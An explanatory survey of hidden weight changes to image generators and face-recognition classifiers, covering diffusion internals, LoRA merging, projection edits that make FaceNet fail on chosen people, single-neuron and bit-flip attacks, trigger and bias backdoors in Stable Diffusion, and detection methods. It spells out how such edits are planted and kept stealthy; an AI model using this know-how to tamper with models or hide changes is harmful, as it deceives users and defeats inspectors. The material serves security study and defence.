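# Hidden changes to the weights of image generators: backdoors, watermarks and model theft compared with targeted misclassification

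## How an image generator works and who can change its weights

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. What it draws depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training. Developers distribute the weights in a file called a checkpoint, which other people download and run on their own computers or build into their own services. A large checkpoint holds billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will draw by reading them. Someone who alters the file can make the model draw a zebra for some users who ask for a cat, while barely changing its other pictures.

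Weight manipulation is any deliberate change to a model's weights that its user hasn't been told about. Often the change is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until an input contains the trigger, which is a word, phrase, pattern or meaning that the attacker chose. The best understood case is targeted misclassification, which affects classifiers, models that assign a label to an input. For example, someone edits a face recognition model so that it makes errors on a few chosen people and stays accurate on everybody else. An image generator assigns no labels, so it is unclear what the equivalent attack would be or who would notice it. Owners also change weights to plant a watermark that lets them recognise their model or its pictures later, and a thief may copy weights without changing them.

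### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models. The design's three main parts are a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder.

The text encoder splits a prompt such as "a cat on a sofa" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The program then fills a grid, called a latent, with random noise. The latent is much smaller than the final picture because Rombach and colleagues had first trained a separate pair of networks to compress pictures and restore them. They tried shrinking each side by factors from 1 to 32. At a factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide, and every later step takes less computation.

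The denoiser receives the noisy latent and the prompt vectors and estimates the noise in the latent. The program subtracts part of that estimate from the latent and passes the result back to the denoiser. This cycle repeats for between 25 and 1,000 rounds in the earlier diffusion models that Rombach and colleagues discuss. After the last round, the image decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

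The denoiser acquires this ability from pictures with captions. The training program mixes a known noise ε into the latent of a picture, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, τ(y) stands for the vectors of the caption y, and ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Nothing in this expression refers to truth or to the user's wishes. If the captions in the training data pair "cat" with pictures of zebras, the same procedure produces a model that draws zebras.

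Stable Diffusion has about 860 million weights in its denoiser and 123 million in its text encoder, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). An attacker who changes only the text encoder therefore changes about an eighth of these weights, but controls everything the denoiser receives from the prompt.

### Cross-attention, and what the key and value matrices do

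The prompt vectors steer the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = W_Q φ(z_t), K = W_K τ(y) and V = W_V τ(y). Here φ(z_t) is the denoiser's current description of the latent, place by place, and the three W's are weight matrices. The first gives every place in the picture a query. The key matrix W_K and the value matrix W_V give every token of the prompt a key and a value. The layer compares each query with each key, divides by the square root of the key's length d to keep the scores moderate, and uses the softmax function to turn the scores for one place into positive shares that add up to 1. The place then receives the values of the tokens, mixed in those shares.

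Suppose one place scores 3 against "cat" and 1 against "sofa", and ignore the other words. The softmax gives "cat" a share of 0.88 and "sofa" 0.12, so the place receives mostly the value of "cat". Plotting a word's shares across the picture gives a map, and in *A-STAR* (2023) the maps for "cat" and "bird" fall where the cat and the bird appear.

The key matrix determines where in the picture a word has influence, and the value matrix determines what the word contributes there. If someone alters W_V so that the vector for "cat" yields the value that "zebra" used to yield, the parts of the picture that respond to "cat" receive zebra content. The rest of the prompt can keep roughly its old effect, because an edit can change the matrix's output for one input direction without changing it for perpendicular directions. In practice the vectors of different words are not perpendicular, so the edit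 will probably affect other words somewhat.

### Low-rank changes and LoRA adapters

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can act. An edit to a single direction has rank 1, no matter how large the matrix is.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, built a cheap form of fine-tuning on this fact. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They leave the original matrix W frozen and train two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer uses

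W + αBA

where α sets the strength of the addition. (Their own scale factor is α/r, with r the rank; other authors often fold the division into α.) Take a W of 768 by 768 and a rank of 8. A has 8 rows and 768 columns, and squeezes the 768 numbers of the input into 8. B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and spreads those 8 over 768 outputs. Each holds 6,144 numbers, which makes 12,288 together, against 589,824 in W: one forty-eighth.

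The add-on file with all the A's and B's is a LoRA adapter. Hu and colleagues tested the method on language models, where it cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People now publish many ready-made adapters, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) names Civitai and Hugging Face as platforms where they can be found.

A user can load an adapter alongside the model or merge it, which means computing W + αBA once and storing the result as the new W. Hu and colleagues recommend merging because the model then runs as fast as before. Merging also makes the adapter harder to detect, because the new matrix has the same shape as the old one and nothing in its values indicates that they were changed. Only someone who holds a reference copy, a checkpoint known to be unaltered, can subtract it to recover αBA, apart from rounding. If a 768 by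 768 difference has a rank of only 8, that strongly suggests an adapter produced it.

### Newer designs

Much of the research on attacks is based on the 2021 design, which many current generators no longer use. In the first Stable Diffusion models the denoiser was a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and expands it again. Newer ones use a diffusion transformer, which still removes noise step by step but treats the picture as a sequence of tokens. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* that such models commonly join text and picture tokens into one sequence, in which every token can attend to every other. Models built this way have no separate cross-attention layer to edit.

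Joint transformers still have key and value matrices for the text, but some blocks share them with the picture. In Qwen-Image, each block has separate weights for text and picture and lets the two interact in a joint attention step, according to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which only about a third of the blocks keep separate streams for text and picture, and the rest process both in one stream. In the older design, every cross-attention layer received the same vector for "cat" from the text encoder, so an edit could target that vector. In a joint transformer, the vector is fixed only at the input to the first block and then changes from block to block.

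Newer image generators use more text encoders or larger ones. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, which *oboro* (2025) lists as CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-G and T5-XXL, the last with 4.7 billion weights. Its developers trained it to work when any of them is missing. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the version without T5 still won 46% of comparisons against the full version on following the prompt, but only 38% on written text inside the picture. A user short of memory may well leave T5 out, which would also remove any change an attacker had made to it. Other developers have switched to a single large encoder that also handles pictures, such as Qwen3-VL in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) and a Mistral model with 24 billion weights in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025).

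Some generators are autoregressive, meaning they predict each piece of the picture from the pieces before it, much as a language model predicts text. In an addendum to its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) described that model's image generation as autoregressive, unlike its earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model. Weights for autoregressive generators are publicly available too. In November 2026 NVIDIA released those of Nemotron-Labs-Image, with about 30 billion weights, for non-commercial research, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), a Chinese news report. Attacks that corrupt the denoising steps have no direct counterpart in these models, but poisoned training data and altered checkpoints threaten them as much as any other generator.

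### Where the weights can change

A checkpoint passes through several hands between the first training run and the picture on a user's screen, and each of them gets an opportunity:

- Training. The developer sets every weight here. An employee with access to the run can interfere, and so, at a distance, can anyone whose pictures and captions end up in the training data.
- Fine-tuning. This is often the work of a different party, who may have no contact with the original developer.
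- Re-upload. Someone downloads a checkpoint, edits it and publishes it again, under a new name or a confusingly similar one.
- Merging. Hobbyists average several checkpoints or fold adapters into them, and a malicious adapter can bring its planted behaviour along.
- Memory. While the model runs, its weights sit in the memory of some machine, where induced faults can alter them although the file on disk stays intact.

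Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, consider the open platforms a particular weakness because they make it easier to spread a manipulated model. Re-uploading seems to be the easiest route on the list, since it requires no access to the developer's systems, only a user who picks the wrong file.

An adversarial prompt can produce results that resemble those of weight manipulation. The attacker words the input so that an unaltered model draws something it should not. Truong and colleagues describe this as the option left to attackers who cannot modify the weights. The two attacks can be told apart by running an unaltered reference copy of the model with the same prompt and the same starting noise. The copy also misbehaves if the prompt is to blame, but behaves normally if somebody has changed the weights of the suspect model.

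Data poisoning is harder to classify because the attacker plants examples in the training data and never touches the model. The developer's own training run then changes the weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction of influence and groups poisoning with jailbreak prompts, because in both cases data acts on a model. This grouping is reasonable for a survey, but it hides a practical difference. A jailbreak prompt affects only the answer to that prompt. Poisoning changes the weights for everyone who later uses the checkpoint, so it is one way to make hidden changes to a model.

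### Security goals and levels of access

Integrity means that nobody has altered the model without authority, so it still behaves as its publisher made it. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to the model's weights or functionality can obtain or use them. A backdoor violates integrity. Model theft, which is obtaining or using a model's weights or functionality without the owner's permission, violates confidentiality and can leave every weight unchanged. A watermark in the weights fits neither category well, because the owner adds it, usually to prove theft later, and users may never learn of it.

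What an attacker or an inspector can do depends on access. White-box access includes the weights, while black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. In *Responsible Diffusion*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) add a grey-box level, at which the attacker sees the intermediate latents at each denoising step but not the weights. They call the black-box setting the most difficult and the most realistic for an attacker. Black Forest Labs offers both white-box and black-box access within one product line, since it put the weights of FLUX.2 [dev] on Hugging Face and sells FLUX.2 [pro] as a service. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers Images 2.6 through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and a programming interface. Users therefore have black-box access to the model, which produces 4 billion pictures a week.

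These terms describe who can see the weights, not who can change the weights other people use. Anybody can download FLUX.2 [dev] and alter their own copy, but this harms no one until somebody else runs it, so an attacker still has to get the altered copy to a victim. Outsiders can hardly change the weights of a hosted service, but its customers cannot check whether the operator, or an intruder on the operator's machines, has changed them.

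### Measuring an attack, and two meanings of stealth

Researchers usually report two figures for a planted behaviour. One is the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the behaviour appears. If 100 prompts contain the trigger and 93 of the pictures show a zebra, the rate is 93%. A person or another model has to judge whether each picture shows a zebra, and if a model does it, its errors affect the reported rate.

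The second figure concerns everything else the model draws. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from a set of reference pictures, and *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) describes it as widely used. An image classifier called Inception converts every picture into a vector of features. With μ₁ and Σ₁ as the mean and covariance of those vectors for the reference pictures, and μ₂ and Σ₂ for the generated ones,

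FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is closer. An attacker wants a high success rate and an FID near that of the clean model. But FID describes whole collections of pictures, and the prompts behind them will seldom include a trigger that only the attacker knows. A good FID is evidence that ordinary use looks ordinary, and tells an inspector almost nothing about whether a backdoor exists.

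It measures stealth in behaviour, meaning that users who type normal prompts see normal pictures. Stealth in the weights means that someone who examines the numbers finds nothing suspicious. A model can have either without the other. A backdoor that has no visible effect across a million ordinary prompts may still stand out when an inspector subtracts the reference copy's weights from the model's. An edit too small to disturb any statistic of the weights may visibly spoil pictures.

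Hiding a change to the weights is close to impossible if someone can compare the file with the original, because changing even one number changes the checksum (a short fingerprint computed from the whole file). Stealth is useful to an attacker when no reference copy exists or when a difference has an innocent explanation. If an uploader advertises a checkpoint as fine-tuned for watercolours, it should differ from the original in many weights, and a checksum cannot show whether the uploader also made other changes.

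## Targeted misclassification by editing a classifier's weights

The best understood weight attack is also disguised as fine-tuning. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) considers an attacker who downloads a public face recognition model, edits its last layer so that it fails on chosen people, and uploads the result as a fine-tuned version. Developers often retrain only the last layer, so a change there looks ordinary. The edit requires some photographs of the chosen people and a matrix multiplication, but no training. The chosen people don't have to wear or do anything unusual in front of the camera for the attack to work.

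### Faces as directions

FaceNet, the model Zehavi and colleagues tested, decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph (76,800 numbers) into a feature vector of 512 numbers and compares the directions of the two vectors. If the angle between them is below a threshold, it classifies the photographs as showing the same person, and otherwise as showing different people. Because it doesn't rely on a list of names, it also works for people who were absent from the training data. A border post can use such a model to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and police can use one to link sightings from different street cameras.

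Training pushes the feature vectors of all photographs of one person into a narrow cone around one direction, and it spreads the cones of different people apart. A space of 512 dimensions has room for a huge number of cones that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The attack depends on the fact that the length of a feature vector does not affect the decision.

Its main mathematical tool is projection. To project out a direction x, given as a vector of length 1, subtract from every vector v its component along x:

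P_x v = v − (v · x) x

The results all lie in a space with one dimension fewer.

### Scattering one person's photographs

For example, if feature vectors had three dimensions, three photographs of Anna might give (0.1, 0, 1), (−0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1), all close to the direction (0, 0, 1). The first two are 11.4° apart, so a model with a threshold of 60° correctly matches them. Projecting out (0, 0, 1) sets every third coordinate to zero, which leaves (0.1, 0, 0), (−0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0). The model compares only the directions of these vectors, and the first two are now 180° apart, with the third at 90° to both. All these angles exceed the threshold, so the model takes the photographs to be of three different people.

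Ben's photographs lie near the equator, at (1, 0.1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1, 0.1). The projection moves them to (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0), and the angle between them is still 11.4° to the nearest tenth.

Zehavi and colleagues call the result a shattered class. The attacker averages the directions of Anna's photographs in 512 dimensions and projects out that average. This removes what her photographs have in common and leaves the small differences between them, which point in more or less random directions. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so almost every pair of her photographs exceeds the threshold. Other people's vectors lose very little, because a random vector of length 1 has on average 1/512 of its squared length along any given direction, compared with a third in three dimensions.

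Someone treated this way disappears from a watch list, and street cameras can no longer link one sighting of them to the next.

### Making two people match

To merge two people into one class, the attacker projects out the difference between their directions. Suppose Anna's direction is (1, 0, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1, 0), 90° apart. Projecting out the difference, (1, −1, 0), sends both to (0.5, 0.5, 0). A third person at (0, 0, 1) doesn't move and is still at 90° to Anna and Ben. Anna and Ben can then each pass a check against the other's passport photograph.

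The merged cone is wider than the original ones. Two photographs of Anna at (1, 0, 0.1) and (1, 0, −0.1) are 11.4° apart. Merging moves them to (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.1). The part they share shrinks from 1 to 0.71 while the difference between them stays the same, so the angle grows to 16.1°. Zehavi and colleagues counteract this by stretching the space along the merged direction by about √2, which brings the angle back to 11.4°. A larger stretch would narrow the merged cone further but also distort the angles between other people.

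These changes don't require a new layer. The last layer of such a network usually multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and a projection is also a matrix, P. Since P(Wh) = (PW)h, the attacker can store PW in place of W, and the stored matrix keeps the same dimensions. Further edits can be made the same way, even by attackers who don't know of each other.

### The tests on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues computed each edit from 90% of a person's photographs, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They measured benign accuracy, meaning accuracy on everybody else, with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of 3,000 pairs of photographs that show the same person and 3,000 that show different people.

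Zehavi and colleagues first edited models to stop matching photographs of one celebrity, an edit they call shattering, and tested it on ten celebrities separately. The edited models failed to match two photographs of the targeted celebrity in 97.02% to 98.31% of cases. With all ten edits in one model, the lowest failure rate was 96.39%, and benign accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Merging, which makes a model match two different people, worked even on people who look nothing alike. The model matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson in 98.47% of pairs. Zehavi and colleagues report that an earlier weight attack on face recognition, by Dumford and Scheirer, succeeded only about 37% of the time.

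They also edited randomly chosen people, using two versions of FaceNet with different training data and a second test set, SLLFW:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before the edit | Shattering succeeds | Merging succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 99.53% | 67.52% |

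No edit in the table lowered benign accuracy by more than 0.19 percentage points. The drop in merging comes from the threshold. The mismatched pairs in LFW often look very different, while SLLFW pairs people who resemble each other. The testers choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on each dataset, and separating lookalikes takes a smaller angle. Because merging widens the cone, more of the merged pairs then fall outside the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues suggest that an operator could weaken merging by setting the threshold on SLLFW. But this would also help an attacker who wants to hide someone, since shattering succeeds more often when the threshold is strict.

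A model can take only a limited number of edits. In *WIP*, a workshop paper on work in progress, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) merged 40 pairs of people in one FaceNet model, and its accuracy on everyone else fell from 99.8% to 89.8%. Shattering 40 people lowered accuracy by only about 3%, but with still more people in one model, the attack began to fail on its targets.

These figures all come from a single architecture. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that the feature vectors of several leading systems lie close to a smaller subspace, and that the edit works less well on those systems. This fits the geometry, because when fewer directions are in use, each person's feature vectors have a larger component along whichever one the attacker removes. They call this property a weak defence and propose a way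 for an attacker to overcome it.

### How the edit can show

Projection detectably lowers the rank of the matrix. Training is noisy, so a trained weight matrix with 512 rows almost certainly has rank 512. After one projection it has rank 511, and after ten it normally has rank 502. An inspector can compute the singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions, and count the zeros. This test doesn't require a reference copy or photographs. Zehavi and colleagues checked that the other singular values hardly change.

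A model whose last layer has full rank may still have been attacked, since Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant of the edit that keeps full rank. Reduced rank doesn't prove an attack either. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar operation for privacy: they project the directions that carry identity out of image features, so that a system built for searching pictures can't also recognise faces. A developer who folded such a projection into the last layer would reduce its rank for a legitimate reason.

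An inspector who has a copy of the unaltered model can learn more. The difference between the original weights W and the edited weights P_xW is the matrix x(xᵀW), which has rank 1, whereas retraining the whole layer would normally change it in many directions. In principle, the inspector could then run photographs through the unaltered model and look for a person whose vectors point along x.

Khan and colleagues leave the weights aside and watch the model at work. The edit changes only the last layer, so the layers before it still tell people apart correctly. Khan and colleagues take 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people, and measure the distances within these pairs at the last layer and at an earlier one. They fit a normal distribution to each set of distances. For a new pair, each layer then gets a score

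p_different / (p_same + p_different)

where the two p's are the densities of the observed distance under the two distributions. For a merged pair the score is near 1 at the earlier layer and near 0 at the last one. The system raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than a set amount.

Khan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 models with one merged pair each and 1,000 models with four shattered people each. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the defence caught 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of shattered people. At that rate, a border post making 50,000 comparisons a day would still get about 50 false alarms daily. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the defence caught 92.5% of merged pairs. It needs no clean copy of the model, and it points to the people affected, which a checksum can't do. It is weaker when the merged people look alike, because the earlier layer's result is also uncertain,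 and it depends on the attacker not having changed the earlier layers.

### One neuron, or a few bits

Other attacks aim at a single image instead of a person. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, suppose that a model's owner keeps a secret validation set, a list of inputs with the outputs that the intact model gave, and reruns it to check for tampering. The attacker hasn't seen this list. With F as the original output and F_a as the altered one, the attack succeeds if

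|F(u) − F_a(u)| ≤ ε for every u in the validation set, and |F(u′) − F_a(u′)| ≥ Δ for one trigger image u′

where ε is tiny or zero and Δ is large enough to change the label. One neuron can achieve this. It adds

D · max(⟨φ, w⟩ − b, 0)

to the output, where φ is the feature vector of the input, w is a weight vector that points towards the features of the trigger, b is a cut-off and D sets the strength. The neuron outputs zero unless φ reaches far enough along w. In a space of many dimensions hardly any other input does so, and the neuron therefore stays silent on a validation set that the attacker knows almost nothing about.

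*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020) had already posed the problem. According to Tyukin and colleagues, it could guarantee a probability of success of at most 1 − M·2⁻ⁿ, for M validation inputs and n dimensions. With 1,000 inputs, this exceeds 0.999 at n = 20 but is negative at n = 9, where it guarantees nothing. Tyukin and colleagues showed that the probability can come arbitrarily close to 1 in any fixed number of dimensions if the attacker can find a trigger image with almost exactly the right features.

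In Tyukin and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the attack worked 20 times out of 20 when they added a neuron and 17 out of 20 when they overwrote an existing one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an added neuron worked 13 out of 20 times. That network used on average only about 9 of its 128 features for each picture, which makes the attack harder. They could remove any one of 85 of the 128 neurons in the attacked layer without changing any answers on the validation set, so they recommend pruning such neurons and making layers narrower. They also recommend computing checksums while the model runs. Their experiments let pixels take any real value, but image files usually store whole numbers, and they didn't measure how much rounding would weaken the attack.

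Tyukin and colleagues have to compute a trigger image and get it to the model, whereas the attack in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) works on an ordinary, unaltered picture. It flips a few bits in the stored weights so that the model gives this picture a wrong label of the attacker's choice. The attack uses optimisation to choose the bits, balancing success on the picture against errors on a small sample of other pictures, with a limit on the number of flips. It changes only the weights that feed the correct label and the chosen wrong one. Against ResNet-18, an image classifier with 8-bit weights, this single-sample attack succeeded every time, needed 7.37 flips on average and reduced accuracy on other pictures by 0.09%. Bai and colleagues assume the attacker can alter the memory of the machine that runs the model. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*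 describes a later attack of this kind that flips only one bit.

### A definition, and whether these are backdoors

These attacks fit one definition. Somebody turns a classifier f into an altered version f̂ by changing its weights, having chosen a set T of inputs and a wrong answer g(x) for each x in T. This is targeted misclassification if

f̂(x) = g(x) for nearly all x in T, while the accuracy of f̂ outside T is about that of f.

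For Zehavi and colleagues, x is a pair of photographs, and T contains every pair that shows the chosen person (or one of each of the two chosen people), including photographs not yet taken. For Bai and colleagues, T is one existing picture, and nothing in their method makes the error carry over to another picture of the same object. For Tyukin and colleagues, T is one image made for the purpose. Their condition is stricter about other inputs, because every output on the validation set must stay the same, not just the average accuracy. It is also looser, because it doesn't depend on whether any answer is correct. They derived one of their triggers from a plain grey square, which has no correct digit label.

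Researchers disagree on whether a planted error without an artificial trigger is a backdoor. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) defines a backdoor by a predetermined pattern in the input, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. On a narrow reading, this definition excludes the edits of Zehavi and colleagues, who nonetheless call them backdoors. Bai and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks, which poison the training data, from weight attacks, which change a finished model. But they also present a weight attack that responds to a trigger, so their distinction depends on how the model is changed, not on how it then behaves.

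A broader definition, in which the trigger can be any condition the attacker chose, is more useful here. It covers the face recognition edit, where the condition is a person's identity. The single-picture attack of Bai and colleagues is a borderline case, because only one picture and perhaps a few near copies meet its condition.

The lack of an artificial trigger matters mostly for defence. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) protects face recognition by using a vision-language model to detect triggers and noise to neutralise them. If the targeted person's face is bare, this method has no trigger to detect. However, the attacker can't switch the planted error off. Anyone who compares two photographs of the targeted person will probably see the model fail, whereas an attacker who relies on a particular pattern of makeup can keep that pattern out of every test. But an inspector who doesn't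 know whom the attacker chose would have to test the right person among millions.

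## What counts as an error when the model makes pictures

If a face recognition model treats two photographs of Anna as two people, anyone who knows her can confirm the error, but an image generator's prompt, such as "a cat on a sofa", has no single correct picture. The cat may be grey or ginger, and the same model draws a different one each time it starts from different noise. Unaltered models also make mistakes, such as putting the cat beside the sofa, so a bad picture is weak evidence of tampering. An altered model can still produce a picture that matches its prompt perfectly.

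To adapt the definition of targeted misclassification, replace the wrong answer with a property B that a picture can have, and the single output with a probability. Let G be a reference copy of the generator and Ĝ the altered version. The attacker chooses a set T of prompts, and the attack works if

For nearly all prompts x in a set T, the probability that the image has property B differs greatly between the altered generator Ĝ and the original generator G. The two generators produce almost the same distribution of images for other prompts.

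The probabilities are taken over the starting noise. An error here is a departure from what the unaltered model would have drawn, whether or not the picture is accurate. The attacker in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), an early work on the subject, wants the model to show a designated behaviour when the trigger activates the backdoor and to stay useful the rest of the time. These two aims correspond to the two halves of the definition.

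### Five kinds of target

A classifier outputs only a label, so an attacker has nothing else to change. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, point out that a picture contains more information and gives an attacker more to tamper with. They swapped objects, changed styles and inserted patches in the pictures of Stable Diffusion. Together with two kinds of change from other work, this gives five targets:

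- A swapped object. The prompt asks for a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella, and the trigger makes the model draw a cat there.
- A changed style. The dog is still a dog, but the photograph comes out in black and white.
- An inserted patch. A small preset image, such as a logo, appears in one corner of an otherwise normal picture.
- A fixed image. Every triggered input produces the same picture of a hat, whatever else the input contains.
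- A shifted frequency. The model still draws doctors when a prompt asks for them, but far more of them than before are men, or wear glasses.

A user who checks each picture against its prompt will not notice that a feature has become more common. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, altered only features that the prompt leaves open, and made the chosen feature 4 to 8 times as common. They estimate that an attack costs $12 to $18. *AutoDebias* (2025) uses their method to build test models. In one of its examples, prompts containing both "president" and "writing" produce a bald president in a red tie; in another, Nike T-shirts appear as product placement on people whose clothes the prompt doesn't mention. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) treats planted bias as a reduction in the range of a model's outputs. In the milder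 version, the range shrinks only if the prompt contains a trigger, while in the extreme version the biased content may appear without one.

An inspector can recognise a fixed image from one picture, but needs many pictures to detect a change in how often a feature appears. Suppose that half the doctors drawn by an unaltered model wear glasses, and 70% of those drawn by the altered one do. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the inspector needs about 93 pictures from each model and has to know to count glasses. There is also no correct share of doctors with glasses. National statistics might show that a model is unrepresentative, but only a comparison with the unaltered model can show that somebody changed it.

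### Judging whether the attack worked

If the target is a fixed image, a program can measure how far the output is from it, pixel by pixel. In one set of tests in *VillanDiffusion* (2023), the mean squared error was 0.252 for the unaltered model and 0.0002 for a model whose training data was 70% poisoned. The attack also made the model somewhat worse in ordinary use, with an FID of 22.7 compared with 13.9 for the unaltered model (lower is better).

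Checking the other targets requires a method that recognises content. An image classifier assigns each picture a label from a fixed list, which works better for dogs and cats than for moods or styles. CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures with captions, turns a picture and a text into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is the CLIP score. A program can count a picture as a cat if its CLIP score is higher with "a photo of a cat" than with "a photo of a dog". A vision-language model can answer a question about the picture, such as whether it shows a cat. People can judge objects, moods and styles, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree about borderline pictures.

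A low CLIP score between picture and prompt can reveal a swapped object, but it reveals little about the attack of Naseh and colleagues, because the pictures it produces still match their prompts. *Data Poison Diffusion Models*, by Pan and Yao, accordingly uses two definitions of success: the picture doesn't match its prompt, or it contains the trigger pattern. If the prompt asks for a dog and the picture shows a dog with a planted patch, the attack succeeds only under the second definition.

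Suppose a researcher gives a model with no backdoor 1,000 prompts for a dog, each with a supposed trigger word, and it draws 1,000 dogs. If the judge mistakes 5% of dogs for cats, it will count about 50 cats, and the researcher will report a 5% success rate for an attack that doesn't exist. With 100 prompts, the count will usually be between 1 and 9.

Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f its false positive rate. The reported rate is

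R = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives p = (R − f) / (s − f). With s = 90% and f = 5%, a true rate of 80% appears as 73%. Rare features suffer more. If an attack makes a feature 8 times as common, raising it from 2% of pictures to 16%, this judge reports a rise from 6.7% to 18.6%, which is less than threefold.

Researchers can guard against this by running the judge on the reference copy's pictures for the same prompts. If it finds cats in 5% of those too, the trigger probably did nothing. This comparison assumes that the judge is equally reliable on both models' pictures, which may be false if the altered model draws slightly worse ones.

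A success rate also leaves out side effects. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) examines encoder attacks that shift meanings more widely than the trigger requires. It proposes measuring how far the encoder's vectors have drifted and how much this harms the tasks that depend on them.

### A backdoor that spreads through training pictures

When a classifier is trained on a generator's pictures, there are again labels, so its answers can be right or wrong. Developers who have few labelled photographs sometimes use an image generator to make more training pictures. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), the generator produces pictures that match the prompt but hides a pattern in those of one class. Every training label is correct, but the classifier learns to associate the pattern with that class and later assigns the class to other pictures that carry the pattern. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026)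 reports that backdoors also passed from diffusion models to classifiers on several datasets, including one of traffic signs.

Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) infected one copy of Stable Diffusion and trained many classifiers on its pictures in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*. If a prompt for a cat contains a trigger word, the infected model draws another animal, such as a dog, and adds a small pattern to the picture. The classifier developer's program labels the picture "cat" because the prompt asked for a cat, so the classifier learns that the pattern means "cat". An attacker can then make the classifier label a photograph of a dog "cat" by adding the pattern to it. The attacker doesn't have to do anything between infecting the model and using the pattern, because the trigger words appear in ordinary prompts.

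Al Nahian and colleagues' main setting for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, combined 4,000 real photographs with 10,000 generated ones, 5% of which carried the pattern. Seven classifier designs then gave the attacker's label to 98.51% of patterned pictures on average, with a low of 97.16%. The generated pictures also raised accuracy on normal photographs, for instance from 80.01% to 83.03% in the small network ResNet-20, so a developer would have seen an improvement. In a separate test, the trigger appeared in 0.5% of prompts, which gives about 50 patterned pictures in 10,000, and the attack still succeeded half the time. At 2%, it succeeded 94.21% of the time.

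The backdoor also affected classes that the attack had not used. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ResNet-20 gave the attacker's label to 94.67% of patterned pictures from the nine classes used in the attack and to 83.94% across all classes. Al Nahian and colleagues tested five more designs on a third dataset, TinyImageNet, bringing the total to twelve. Each was trained on pictures from the same kind of infected generator. The backdoor worked in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium too, a newer joint transformer, which they tested without its large T5 text encoder. The success rate was 91.30% for birds labelled as cats, although some pictures came out grainy.

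Average scores on ordinary pictures barely distinguished the infected model from the original, with mean CLIP scores of 0.308 and 0.313 respectively for 100 dog prompts. Most triggered pictures also passed a check in which a vision-language model confirmed the false label. The correction for judges' errors doesn't cover this case, because a false positive rate measured on ordinary pictures doesn't apply to pictures made to mislead the judge.

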